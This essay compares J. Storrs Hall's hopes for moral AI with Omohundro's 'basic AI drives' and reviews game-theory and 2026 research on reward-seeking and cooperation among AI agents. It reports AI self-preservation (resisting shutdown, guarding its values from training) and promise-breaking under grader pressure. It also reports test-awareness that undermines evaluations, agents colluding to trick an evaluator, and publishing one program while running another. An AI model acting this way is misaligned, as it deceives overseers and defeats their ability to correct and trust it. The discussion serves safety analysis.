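In "The Basic AI Drives", a paper for a 2008 conference on artificial general intelligence, the American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro described what a sufficiently advanced AI would tend to do whatever its goals were. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless the designers explicitly counteract them. He argued that such AIs will try to improve themselves, act rationally, protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently, and preserve their utility functions.

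Much of this matches Hall. Self-improvement and rationality roughly correspond to his love of knowledge and long horizon, and self-protection is a form of self-interest. Both men also reasoned by asking what would be useful for almost any purpose.

Hall saw that a machine has no basis for changing its values and asked how it could ever grow. Omohundro looked at the same problem from the machine's point of view and concluded that it would protect its utility function. A machine that values books, for example, would refuse a change that made it enjoy burning them.

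Omohundro allowed some exceptions, one of which bears directly on Hall's berserkers. The proof that V can never beat U assumes that changing the function affects only what the machine itself does. If others can see the machine's values, the change also affects what they do. Omohundro suggested that an AI might add a desire for revenge, even when revenge harms it, to its utility function and show this to its enemies, who would then leave it alone. So the absence of berserker emotions is not a dependable invariant. Hall had said that it would last where usable alternatives existed, but an AI facing a dangerous rival and no police might not have one.

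Omohundro added a drive to avoid counterfeit utility, meaning a high score a machine gets by tampering with its own scoring. His example came from Lenat's Eurisko, which rated its rules of thumb by their usefulness. One rule got a high rating by finding valuable rules and listing itself among their creators. Omohundro thought an AI that understood its own goals would guard against such tricks, since a tampered score would not help it achieve those goals.

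He warned that even a robot built only to play chess will, without special precautions, resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and take resources without regard for anyone's safety. Hall had used nearly the same traits to argue that AIs would be moral.

Omohundro and Hall differ mostly in whether they consider other agents. Omohundro considered one agent with an arbitrary goal, while Hall imagined an agent among many others that could reward it, cheat it or refuse to deal with it. Each could be right about his own case, but Omohundro's warning depends on fewer conditions. It holds for a machine that is alone or among weaker ones, while Hall's hope depends on other agents being strong enough to influence the machine. Omohundro's argument also gives some reason for hope, since an AI with a good utility function would defend that too.

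Early signs of the behaviour Omohundro described may already exist. *A Science of Scheming*, Apollo Research's public list of its work on AIs that covertly pursue the wrong goals, includes an October 2026 report that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 sometimes considers how its actions in training will shape its later behaviour. A system has to notice that connection before it can protect its values from training, though noticing it is still far from acting on it.

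### What changes the motives, if the machine has no reason to?

Hall ended his lecture by predicting that AIs would come to understand things more deeply than we do and that their motivations would change "beyond current recognition". He also expected that in fifty years AIs would be essentially the only really moral creatures, and that people would learn morals from them. These predictions are hard to reconcile with his account of the learning AI. If the AI has no basis for changing its utility function, something else must change it, and Hall needs a reason to think the change would be an improvement.

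One possibility is copying error. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) describes an experiment on language models, the systems behind chatbots, that comes close to Hall's chain of successors. The researchers gave a model a fondness for owls, then trained each successor, for ten generations, on sequences of numbers with no visible connection to owls. The fondness still carried over, as earlier work on such hidden transfer would suggest, but it faded. It appeared in 56 percent of test answers in the first generation and 21 percent in the tenth, compared with none of 300 answers from the original, untreated model. A measurement of the models' internal activity fell less, to about half its starting level or slightly more.

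So a trait can outlast ten rounds of retraining and still weaken, and part of it can remain inside a model that shows it less often. No model in the chain was trying to keep its successor fond of owls, so the experiment is a fair illustration of what happens to a value that nobody defends and nothing selects for. Hall's machines would design their successors deliberately and could check for losses, so they ought to do better.

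The other possibility is selection. Hall's example of steam engines fits this case better than his rational machine does, because developers today don't need a model's consent to change it, just as engineers don't need an engine's approval to redesign it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that the kinds of attempt that scored well become more common. This process can strengthen or weaken the model's existing motives. Which traits last depends on what the grader rewards and what other traits are reinforced along with it.

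### Which traits does training select?

Biologists have a tool for this, the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970. It gives the change in a trait's average level over a generation. When offspring copy their parents faithfully, the change equals the covariance between the trait and reproductive success, divided by average reproductive success.

The equation applies to training if reward replaces reproductive success. For example, a fifth of a model's answers might be boastful. Tone doesn't affect the grade, but the boastful answers score 0.6 on average because they also happen to be more thorough, while the others average 0.4. The covariance between boastfulness and score is 0.032, and the average score is 0.44. If training multiplies each kind of answer in proportion to its score, the boastful share rises by 0.032/0.44, or about 7 points, from 20 percent to 27. After ten such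 rounds it is about 94 percent.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to actual training. Its first experiment uses a simple learner with a fixed list of possible actions for each prompt. The reward rule stayed the same, and only the correlation between trait and reward varied. A trait became more common when it was positively correlated with reward and rarer when the correlation was negative. In later experiments with small language models, reinforcement learning also strengthened or suppressed traits that the reward did not target.

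In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research ask which pressures make some traits more common during reinforcement learning. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies those pressures so that researchers can test claims they had previously argued about only in words. The team checked the framework against several training pipelines. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward for its own sake.

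Variety would have this effect because it limits how much practice a task-specific trick gets. If 10,000 practice attempts are split evenly between two tasks, a trick that works on only one of them gets at most 5,000. With a hundred tasks, it gets at most 100, while a strategy that works everywhere can still be practised on all 10,000. Working out what the grader wants and doing it is such a strategy. *Physics of RL* presents a toy model of this reasoning, in which reward-seeking competes with skills specific to each task. If reward-seeking gives some advantage on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as the specific skills do, then enough variety makes it win, even when it starts out very rare. The essay describes the model's assumptions as strong and unrealistic, including the assumption that getting better at a task directly does nothing to help the reward-seeking approach.

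A general strategy of this kind is very like one of Hall's invariants. It is useful in nearly every environment, so training keeps it, but no designer would have put it on the list of invariants.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested whether real training produces reward-seeking. A model that seeks its grader's approval and a model that follows its developers' intent behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, so the researchers separated the two by changing the model's beliefs. They wrote fake articles and textbook pages stating, for example, that graders prefer one way of writing a loop in code while users prefer another, and trained one copy of the model on them. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.

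They then gave both copies the same tasks. If the first copy uses a style in 80 percent of its programs and the second in 30 percent, the 50-point gap measures how far the model follows the grader when the grader and the user disagree. Using opposite pairs addresses the objection that the documents might merely have primed the model to use a certain style.

The main subject was OpenAI's o3 at several points during a capability-only training run with no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and the company's leadership, the gap stayed small and changed much less. So the model had become more responsive to graders in particular.

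The researchers also tried a case with moral content. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, and then found that it could not finish the task without it. These are the rates at which it broke its promise, from the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*:

| | Documents: grader rewards finishing the task | Documents: grader rewards honesty | Gap |
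|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The measure held up when Højmark and colleagues checked it on models whose leanings they already knew. Redwood Research had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on its tests. That version's average gap on one coding feature was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. A second model, which had adopted cheating less fully, moved far less.

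This kind of training does not always produce reward-seeking, though. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The o3 result is evidence about one company's training run, and the amount and variety of training may well matter, as the toy model suggests.

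A model might also seek reward because it wants approval for its own sake, or because it wants something else and seeks approval so that nobody changes it. Omohundro's drive to protect a utility function would produce the second motive, and the gap doesn't show which motive a model has. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward is only one of several things such an AI might care about, and that motives close to reward-seeking are at least comparably plausible. Hall's AI, which wants its own ideas in the next generation, would have one of these motives.

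### What this means for choosing invariants

Hall looked for invariants by asking what a rational machine would want to keep. For systems that developers train, it makes more sense to ask what training rewards, which can differ with each grader. A builder who wants honesty to last has to make sure that honest answers score better, including on tasks where a lie would be hard to catch.

There is some evidence that training can also spread good traits. OpenAI rewarded models for truthfulness, openness to correction and similar qualities in realistic scenarios, and found broad improvements on tests of good behaviour. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on a smaller open model. The traits carried over to subjects outside the training and held up better when prompts pushed the model to adopt a bad persona. Results on other models were much weaker,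 which they attributed mainly to the quality of their data and to newer models having less room to improve. This supports Hall's advice to start machines out with good versions, but it doesn't show how well those versions would survive long further training for capability. The o3 experiment doesn't show this either, because those models had received no safety training to lose.

Recognising a good version is harder. Late in its training, o3 kept its promise 91 percent of the time when it had learned that graders reward honesty. Someone who had watched it only under those conditions would have called it honest. Hall's far-sighted AI is honest for a similar reason. It tells the truth because clever neighbours, like o3's graders, would catch it lying, and it stays honest only as long as it expects to be caught.

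Apollo Research had this difficulty when it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. According to Apollo's summary, the model falsified data labels in 0.17 percent of runs, compared with 36 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41 to 51 percent of samples, its output also mentioned that it might be in a test. Because of these mentions and because testing lasted only three days, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

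## 2006 to 2007: cooperation among many AIs as the source of moral improvement

The honesty of Hall's far-sighted AI depends on the presence of other clever AIs. Hall expected many AIs of comparable ability because he thought machines would pass human level slowly. In the 2006 lecture and in chapter 20, he argued that dealing with one another would improve these AIs morally. He based this argument on two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980.

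### Axelrod's tournaments

Axelrod asked game theorists to send him programs that would play the Prisoner's Dilemma many times against the same opponent, so that each program could respond to what its opponent did earlier. Fourteen people sent entries. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program, against a copy of itself and against a program that moved at random. The payoffs were the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the program with the highest total won.

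The psychologist Anatol Rapoport won with the simplest entry, tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Axelrod then held a larger tournament, with 62 entries from experts and computer hobbyists. Tit-for-tat won again, as he recounts on the *Complexity of Cooperation Web Site*.

Tit-for-tat never outscores its opponent in a match, since it cheats only after the opponent does. It won the tournament because it and other cooperative programs kept earning 3 points when they played one another, while the cheaters mostly earned 1 among themselves. Axelrod also ran a version in which programs that scored well had more copies in the next generation. Programs that exploited naive opponents did well for a while, then declined as their victims died out.

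### Why repetition makes cooperation pay

Suppose that after each round the same two players have a chance w of playing another. If w is 0.9, they play ten rounds on average. When both play tit-for-tat, each earns 3 per round and expects a total of 3/(1 − w).

A player who faces tit-for-tat could cheat every time. That pays 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, or 5 + w/(1 − w) in total. It could also alternate between cheating and cooperating, which pays 5, then 0, then 5 again, or 5/(1 − w²) in total. Axelrod showed that if neither of these plans beats tit-for-tat, nothing does. The conditions are:

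- Constant cheating does no better when w is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), which is 1/2.
- Alternating does no better when w is at least (5 − 3)/(3 − 0), which is 2/3.

Tit-for-tat is therefore stable when w is at least 2/3, meaning that no lone newcomer with a different strategy can outscore it.

A population of constant cheaters is stable as well, whatever w is. At w = 0.9, the expected totals are these:

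| Your strategy | Against tit-for-tat | Against a constant cheater |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 |
| Constant cheating | 14 | 10 |

A single tit-for-tat player among cheaters earns 9 from each of them, while they earn 10 from one another, so it loses. A small cluster of tit-for-tat players can succeed if its members meet one another often enough. If a fraction p of a member's meetings are with other members, it averages 30p + 9(1 − p), which exceeds 10 once p is above 1/21.

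Cheaters cannot invade a group of tit-for-tat players in the same way. A cheater earns 14 from each tit-for-tat player, while those players earn 30 from one another, and cheaters who cluster earn only 10 from one another. This asymmetry is the best reason to think Hall's optimism has some merit.

Hall called such clusters "mutual admiration societies". In a population of 1,000 cheaters and tit-for-tat players who meet at random, the tit-for-tat players must number more than 60 to outscore the cheaters. But if ten of them can recognise one another and arrange to spend half their meetings together, they average 19.5, nearly twice the cheaters' average. Hall thought AIs would form these groups more reliably than people do because they could keep track of many more individuals in much more detail.

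Somebody still has to supply the first cluster of cooperators. Hall wrote in chapter 20 that AIs in an environment like ours would eventually evolve a morality like ours, and that this morality should be stable if people gave it to them at the start. The arithmetic supports the claim about stability better than the claim about evolution, because cheaters can go on cheating one another forever.

### The moral ladder

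Hall observed that in the evolutionary versions of these games, the strategy that emerges from a population is often slightly nicer than the population's average. As that strategy spreads, it raises the average, and then an even nicer strategy can do well. Hall called this the moral ladder. The nicest strategies "get eaten alive" if they appear too early.

For example, if one of two tit-for-tat players cheats by accident, the other cheats in response, and they keep taking turns cheating. Each then averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. A player who sometimes overlooks an offence can break this cycle and bring both back to 3, but among players who always cheat, the same forgiveness would only lead to more rounds with a score of zero.

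Hall wanted people to teach AIs this pattern so that the AIs would not have to learn it by cheating and suffering for it. An AI would then know that, in any population, its best chance was to be "just a little nicer than everybody else".

This is bad advice near the top of the ladder. In a population without cheaters, players who cooperate unconditionally do as well as tit-for-tat, so nothing prevents their share from growing. But a constant cheater earns 5 a round against each of them, or 50 in total at w = 0.9. If a share q of the population cooperates unconditionally and the rest play tit-for-tat, the first cheater averages 50q + 14(1 − q), which exceeds the 30 that everyone else gets once q is above 4/9. A population that has climbed the ladder can therefore fall back down unless enough of its members retaliate against cheaters.

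The ladder may also not lead to morality. Danielson (2010) observed in *The Moral and Ethical Significance of TIT FOR TAT* that tit-for-tat is remarkably good at getting egoists to cooperate but has had a poor moral reputation from the Sermon on the Mount to Rapoport himself. Unlike Hall's moral rules of 2000, tit-for-tat at w = 0.9 doesn't require players to act against their interests. A selfish player who understands the arithmetic will cooperate at 0.9 and cheat if w drops to 0.3, while a player with a conscience might keep cooperating.

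### What happens when one AI is much stronger?

Hall wrote in chapter 20, under the heading "The Bad News", that AIs might differ in ability far more than people do, and that the differences might depend more on who got an early lead in acquiring resources. He admitted that this could remove the evolutionary pressure toward cooperation.

The usual payoffs assume that mutual cheating hurts both players equally. A much stronger AI might suffer less from it, because it can defend itself or because it doesn't need what the weaker one offers. Suppose that mutual cheating pays the stronger side some larger amount P instead of 1. Constant cheating then does no better than cooperation only if w is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − P):

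| Stronger side's payoff when both cheat | Chance of another round needed for it to cooperate | Its total from constant cheating at w = 0.9 (cooperation pays 30) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | 14 |
| 2.5 | 0.8 | 27.5 |
| 3 | No chance below 1 is enough | 32 |

If the stronger AI gets 3 points per round in a permanent feud, it does as well as it would by cooperating and keeps the extra 2 points from the first round, so it has no selfish reason to cooperate. Strength can also reduce w, because an AI that can destroy its partner, or that will soon outgrow it, may not expect another round.

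In *Beyond AI*, a blog review of Hall's book, Peter McCluskey (2007) complained that Hall noticed this risk but dismissed it thoughtlessly. He quoted Hall as calling it "ludicrous" that a single AI could take over the world by its own efforts. McCluskey agreed that some people imagined an implausibly fast takeoff, but he argued that if AIs improve at different rates for long enough, most of the book's discussion of ethics becomes irrelevant.

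I think McCluskey is right, because compounding can produce a large gap without anything sudden happening. If two AIs start out equal and one improves by 10 percent a month and the other by 5 percent, the first is about ten times as capable as the second after 50 months. Hall's argument against one AI taking off overnight doesn't apply to a gap that grows gradually.

McCluskey compared the weaker side to the Neanderthals, who had little opportunity to adapt while humans accumulated knowledge. He thought it was not obvious whether they would have fared better if they had learned to trade with humans. Hall addressed this kind of doubt by arguing from comparative advantage that AIs would gain by trading even with much less productive partners, though they might still gain more by taking what those partners have.

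### Open source honesty

Hall called publishing the code of a utility function "open source honesty." This would let others see an AI's goals without revealing all its knowledge, so players in a Prisoner's Dilemma would know each other's goals before choosing.

In chapter 20 Hall connected the idea with Newcomb's Problem, a puzzle in decision theory. An almost perfect predictor shows you a glass box with $1,000 in it and a closed box. It has put $1 million in the closed box only if it predicted that you would leave the glass box alone. The contents are fixed before you choose, so taking both boxes seems to gain you $1,000. But people who reason this way usually find the closed box empty. To win, you must be able to bind yourself in advance in a way the predictor can detect. Hall thought that an agent with a guarantee others could trust would be able to cooperate profitably in the many Prisoner's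 Dilemmas of social and economic life.

A utility function by itself is a weak guarantee of how an AI will behave, because in Hall's own model the AI's choices also depend on its world model. An AI that sincerely values fair dealing might still cheat you if it wrongly predicts that you are about to cheat it. Publishing a bad utility function doesn't make anyone safer either, since Bostrom's paperclip maker would be just as dangerous if it proved to everyone that it cares only about paperclips. Publishing the whole program that makes the decision does much more to get selfish players to cooperate.

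### Programs that read each other's code

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz had analysed that possibility in 2004, two years before Hall's lecture. In his version of the game, each player submits a program, and each program reads the other's code before moving. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

CliqueBot is the simplest example. It cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and cheats otherwise. Two CliqueBots get 3 each, even in a single round. A player who switches to any other program faces a cheating CliqueBot and gets at most 1, so neither player has a reason to switch. But CliqueBot also cheats against a program that does the same thing with one variable renamed.

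*Math for AI safety* (2026) presents FairBot alongside CliqueBot. Unlike CliqueBot, FairBot bases its decision on the other program's behaviour. It searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. When two FairBots meet, neither seems able to decide until the other has.

Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, solves the problem. If a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, then the system can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both FairBots cooperate. If it had a proof, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The system can prove this from the two programs' code. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove that both cooperate, and each FairBot finds that proof and cooperates.

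Because real programs can't search for proofs forever, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, used a computer to check the theory for programs with a limit on the length of proof they consider. Two suspicious programs, which cheat unless they can prove that the other will cooperate, do cooperate when the limit is large enough. They also showed that when a suspicious program meets a trusting one, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other will cheat, the suspicious program cheats and the trusting one cooperates, whatever the limit. With the usual payoffs, the suspicious program gets 5 and the trusting one gets 0.

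Transparency doesn't guarantee a fair outcome either, even if nobody lies. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes a folk theorem for these games, under which programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure for itself. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can secure a payoff of 1. A strong AI could therefore publish a program that cheats 60 percent of the time against a partner that always cooperates, and all the time against anyone else. The partner gets 1.2 if it always cooperates and at most 1 if it doesn't, so it cooperates, and the strong AI gets 4.2.

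Reading code is also hard in practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) recounts a 2013 tournament in which arbitrary programs received each other's source code, but analysing it proved so fragile that the top finishers ignored it. The organisers of a later tournament instead gave programs a safe way to simulate their opponents.

### Is the published code the code that runs?

The theory assumes that a program reads the code its opponent will actually run. But an AI can publish an honest program and run another, just as it can publish one utility function and act on another. People have a similar problem judging one another's intentions. *Math for AI safety* notes that they get some evidence from tone of voice and facial expression, and rely on contracts, treaties and audits when more is at stake.

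Duclaux and colleagues proved that publishing code achieves nothing if, for any program either player might submit, there is another that looks the same to the opponent but makes whatever move the player prefers. The only stable outcomes in which each player settles on one program are then those of the ordinary game, so in a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma both players cheat. Testing an AI's behaviour doesn't solve the problem if the AI can recognise a test.

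The team also simulated cases in between, using eight hand-picked programs that each get partial information about their opponent. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removes. They also varied the programs' caution. At a caution of 0.8, a program cooperates only if it is at least 80 percent sure that its opponent is one it would cooperate with.

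At that level of caution, every equilibrium was mutual cheating when transparency was 0.47, but every simulated population ended up cooperating fully when it was 0.48. Programs with a caution of 0.5 needed a transparency of only 0.14 or 0.07, depending on the kind of information, while programs that required certainty needed complete transparency. The sharpness of the threshold probably shouldn't be taken too seriously, because it depends on the list of programs and on an assumption about unsettled questions of proof length. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still produced full cooperation, but there was no single threshold.

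Neural networks pose a further difficulty, because even someone who has a network's complete code and weights can't tell what it will do just by reading them. Hall's proposal requires AIs to publish motives that are genuine and that others can understand, which today's systems don't yet do.

### Experiments with language models

Axelrod's entrants were short programs with fixed rules. Researchers have since put language models in similar games, which tests Hall's expectations more directly.

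Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested six models in four games of this kind, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, and told each model to maximise its own points. In single rounds, the recent models cheated nearly every time. Only GPT-4o, an older model, cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

The researchers then added various arrangements that can make cooperation rational:

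- Repetition: the same players continue with an 80 percent chance of another round, and they see the last three rounds.
- Reputation: players get a new partner each round and see the partner's record. In one version they also see the records of the partner's earlier partners.
- Mediation: players vote for a mediator with a published plan, which moves on behalf of anyone who delegates to it.
- Contracts: players vote on a contract that attaches payments to particular moves.

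The table gives average payoffs on a scale from 0 (everyone cheats) to 100 (everyone cooperates). For the last column, the researchers simulated a population in which models that earn more become more common. They could not run this simulation for reputation.

| Arrangement | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 2 |
| Repetition | 59 | 99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32 | – |
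| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 23 | – |
| Mediation | 70 | 100 |
| Contracts | 80 | 100 |

The last column is good evidence for part of Hall's view. Under the right rules, competition between selfish AIs drove out the cheaters and left a population that cooperated almost all the time. Without such rules, competition made things slightly worse, so selection improves behaviour only if someone has set rules that make good behaviour win.

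The reputation results are less encouraging for mutual admiration societies, which depend on AIs tracking one another's conduct. More detailed records did not help, though the gap between 32 and 23 is small compared with the variation in the results. When playing for reputation, the models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners with no record.

Hall also expected longer memories to favour honesty. *The Memory Curse (2026)* reports that in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, answering without step-by-step reasoning, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99 percent of the time when it was shown one past round and 25 percent when it was shown eighty. Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100 percent of the time at every history length. So the effect of longer memory varied between models, and a model that always cooperates may just be the sort of player that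 cheaters exploit.

Other tests have found models more inclined to cooperate. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes simulated evolution with four newer models from three companies. Strategies that earned more in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma were more likely to reproduce, and a bias toward cooperation appeared in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. This is consistent with the cheating that Tewolde and colleagues saw in single rounds, because repetition gives even a selfish player a reason to cooperate.

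*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) reports seven tournaments in which models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made almost 32,000 decisions. The chance that a match ended after each round was 10, 25 or 75 percent, so w, the chance of another round, was 0.9, 0.75 or 0.25. With the usual payoffs, tit-for-tat is stable at the first two values of w but not at the third. Tournaments like these can therefore show whether a model cooperates out of calculation or habit, provided they test the same model at all three values.

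### Models that write open programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, came closest to testing open source honesty. They first checked whether models could read strategic code by showing them 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asking whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a player who always cooperated. The best model was right 88 percent of the time when the programs' names were hidden, and 84 percent when nearly every meaningful word was scrambled.

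They then had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each program could read its opponent's code as it ran, and after every match the models could study the opponent's program and rewrite their own. They told one kind of agent only to maximise its payoff, told another to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and allowed a third to deceive, including through misleading code.

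The deceptive agents took some points from the cooperative ones but did not do much better than their opponents overall. When the researchers simulated selection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable. Which type took over depended on the starting mix, much as it does with tit-for-tat and constant cheating.

In a second game, two players moved around a grid collecting coins. Taking any coin earned a point, but taking one of the other player's colour also took two points from that player. The plain payoff maximisers took over whatever the starting mix. Hall's ladder therefore worked from some starting points in the first game, which has a simple and famous cooperative strategy, but failed in the second, where the models had to invent one.

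The models also used transparency less than Hall might have hoped. Their programs analysed the opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards, when they relied on the opponent's past behaviour. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner assumed perfect transparency, so no agent could publish one program and run another.

### Cooperation with whom?

Even if AIs learn to cooperate with one another, people benefit only if the AIs cooperate with them too. An AI might score 1 when it and an equal cheat each other, but 3 when it and a person do. People also can't publish their source code, so they would be poor candidates for a society that requires it. Hall warned that AIs "might refuse to deal with us" if we turned out to be the least honest creatures around.

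Other AIs could protect people by refusing to deal with any AI that had cheated a human. This would be a form of reputation, which worked least well of the arrangements in *CoopEval*. The other AIs would also have to care how an AI treats humans, or take that treatment as evidence of how it would treat other AIs.

Cooperation within a group can depend on competition with outsiders. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) describes tournaments in which three models played repeated games in competing teams. For two of them, Qwen3 and Phi4, sustained cooperation required both repeated play and rivalry between groups.

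The more serious problem is that AIs can cooperate against people. Suppose a company has two AIs check each other's work, and both have been cutting corners. If both keep quiet, each gets a reward of 3. If only one reports the other, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both report, each gets 1. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma again, but here the company wants the AIs to "cheat" by reporting each other, because mutual cooperation hides their bad work.

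Something like this may already have happened. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports on a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which AI agents worked together to trick an evaluator. Some ended their own runs to get information for the others, which we would call loyalty in a human team. It is hard to say that such agents were low on Hall's ladder, since they cooperated very well with one another.

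Repeated interaction, contracts and open code can all make a cover-up easier to sustain, just as they make honest trade easier. Duclaux and colleagues therefore suggest controlling how much AIs can learn about one another when people rely on them for oversight, which is nearly the opposite of Hall's proposal. But the people in charge still have good reason to want an AI's motives to be open. To get the benefit of Hall's open source honesty without helping AIs collude, they would need access to an AI's code that other AIs did not have.

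## 2007: stages of machine intelligence and the case for a slow rise

Hall's hopes for cooperation among AIs depend on no single AI getting far ahead of the others. In *Beyond AI* he argued that this was unlikely to happen overnight. He expected machines to take about ten years to go from general, self-improving intelligence to abilities well beyond ours.

### From hypohuman to hyperhuman

People often talk about "human-level AI" as if human ability were a single point. Hall treated it as a wide range, and in chapter 15 of the book he used Greek prefixes to name the stages on either side of it:

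| Stage | Meaning of the prefix | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| Hypohuman | below | Less than a human's |
| Diahuman | across | Somewhere within the human range |
| Epihuman | just above | About that of a thousand very bright people |
| Hyperhuman | far above | About that of a thousand epihuman AIs |

A hyperhuman AI would therefore match a million very bright people.

Parahuman and allohuman describe kinds of AI, not levels. Designers make a parahuman AI (para means "alongside") to live and work with people, so it resembles them enough for each to understand the other. An allohuman AI (allo means "other") has a different mix of abilities from people. It might be very good at statistics but bad at telling when someone is joking. A diahuman AI could be either kind.

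Expressing a machine's ability as a number of bright people is convenient, but it mostly measures output. A machine that does the work of a thousand people might still miss something Einstein would have noticed. Hall himself remarked in his journal paper that people like Newton and Einstein seem to have seen things others could not have seen, however long they took.

### The case against a hard takeoff

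In chapter 20, Hall estimated that only the ten or so most powerful supercomputers in the world could run even a diahuman AI. They cost many millions of dollars, and their owners had bought them for other work. An AI with all of IBM's Blue Gene to itself would still be roughly one ordinary mind. Anything much cleverer would require a major construction project.

The software for a hard takeoff, in which each AI writes a better program for the next one, did not exist either. Automatic programming was one of the least developed parts of AI in 2007, so Hall predicted that early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers", not programmers or computer scientists. He granted, however, that a well-designed AI would probably be a better programmer than a person of similar general ability.

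Learning also takes time. People need years to grow up and about another decade to become expert in a field. Scientists need time to develop a theory, and engineers need more time to make it work. Hall expected the first versions to be full of bugs. He thought that even after years of experience, developers would have the equivalent of "slow, inexperienced humans".

Finally, Hall argued that an AI computer scientist of human ability would "simply add one more scientist to the existing field". If the field has 1,000 equally good researchers and progress is proportional to their number, one more would let it finish a year's work less than nine hours sooner. Hall expected AI to speed up the research noticeably only when the AIs working on it began to rival the whole community of human AI researchers, and by then they would already be epihuman. He thought a breakthrough would speed up research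 before that in a more ordinary way, by attracting money and talented people.

Tyler objected in *How Quickly Will Machine Intelligence Take Off?* that people could clone an AI researcher, and that machines might mature faster than humans. A human scientist takes about thirty years to raise and train, while a second copy of an AI scientist costs only the computer it runs on and starts with everything the first copy learned. A laboratory that can afford 500 copies would enlarge a field of 1,000 researchers by half. Hall's argument about the single scientist therefore depends on his argument that hardware is scarce.

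The hardware point gets weaker the longer the software takes, so slow progress in software could lead to a late but sudden takeoff. Suppose that in 2007 a mind like ours needs a $100 million supercomputer, and nobody works out the program until 2027. If computing becomes 1.5 times cheaper each year, the same machine costs about $30,000 by then. Anyone with $100 million could run more than 3,000 copies on the first day, which is already epihuman on Hall's scale.

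Hall had a partial answer. He thought mature, efficient software might run a human-equivalent mind on 10 teraops (ten trillion operations a second), but early versions would need much more. Inefficient software would use up some of the spare hardware, but it would also leave the AI many easy improvements to make.

Hall returned to the economics of self-improvement in a 2008 paper, "Engineering Utopia". He argued that an AI would have to earn its living, could spend only a small part of its resources on improving itself, and would do better to buy its chips from Intel than to design them. Tyler replied that a small share of a very large income is an enormous research budget, and that an AI might overtake Intel if Intel's progress was too slow for it. But he broadly agreed with Hall's conclusion. He thought that companies such as Google were already self-improving systems of people and machines,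 in which the machines would gradually take over more of the work. On that view, there need not be a sudden jump when the last human is no longer involved.

### Hijacked computers and Minsky's guess

Hall allowed two exceptions to his argument. One was the botnet, a network of PCs that criminals have hijacked over the internet, usually to send spam. Somebody might develop a rogue AI on a botnet without paying for a supercomputer.

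Whether that would work depends on how much computing power a mind needs. In *Is AI Near a Takeoff Point?* (2006), Hall gave a range of 10 to 10,000 teraops. The low end follows Moravec, who assumed that programs could take shortcuts. The high end comes from Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, who assumed that they would have to simulate the brain in more detail. In the book, Hall estimated that the whole internet had enough computing power for about 10,000 minds by Moravec's measure or 10 by Kurzweil's, which is about 100,000 teraops either way. He doubted that a botnet could collect even a fraction of 1 percent of that. Half a percent would be 500 teraops, enough for 50 minds by Moravec's measure but only a twentieth of one by Kurzweil's.

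Hall thought the requirement for a botnet would be nearer Kurzweil's estimate, because splitting a mind among many distant PCs with slow connections is inefficient. The builders would also have to fight off security experts while still working out how to make an AI. He expected botnet AIs eventually, but didn't expect them to be the first AIs.

His other exception was that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, might be right that a mind needs very little computing power. In that case almost any university or business computer centre in 2007 could have run one. Hall pointed out that an aeroplane flies with far fewer moving parts than a bird, and suggested that a machine might likewise think with far fewer parts than a brain. Anyone who found a simple, general way of learning would then have plenty of hardware for rapid self-improvement, and could use it openly.

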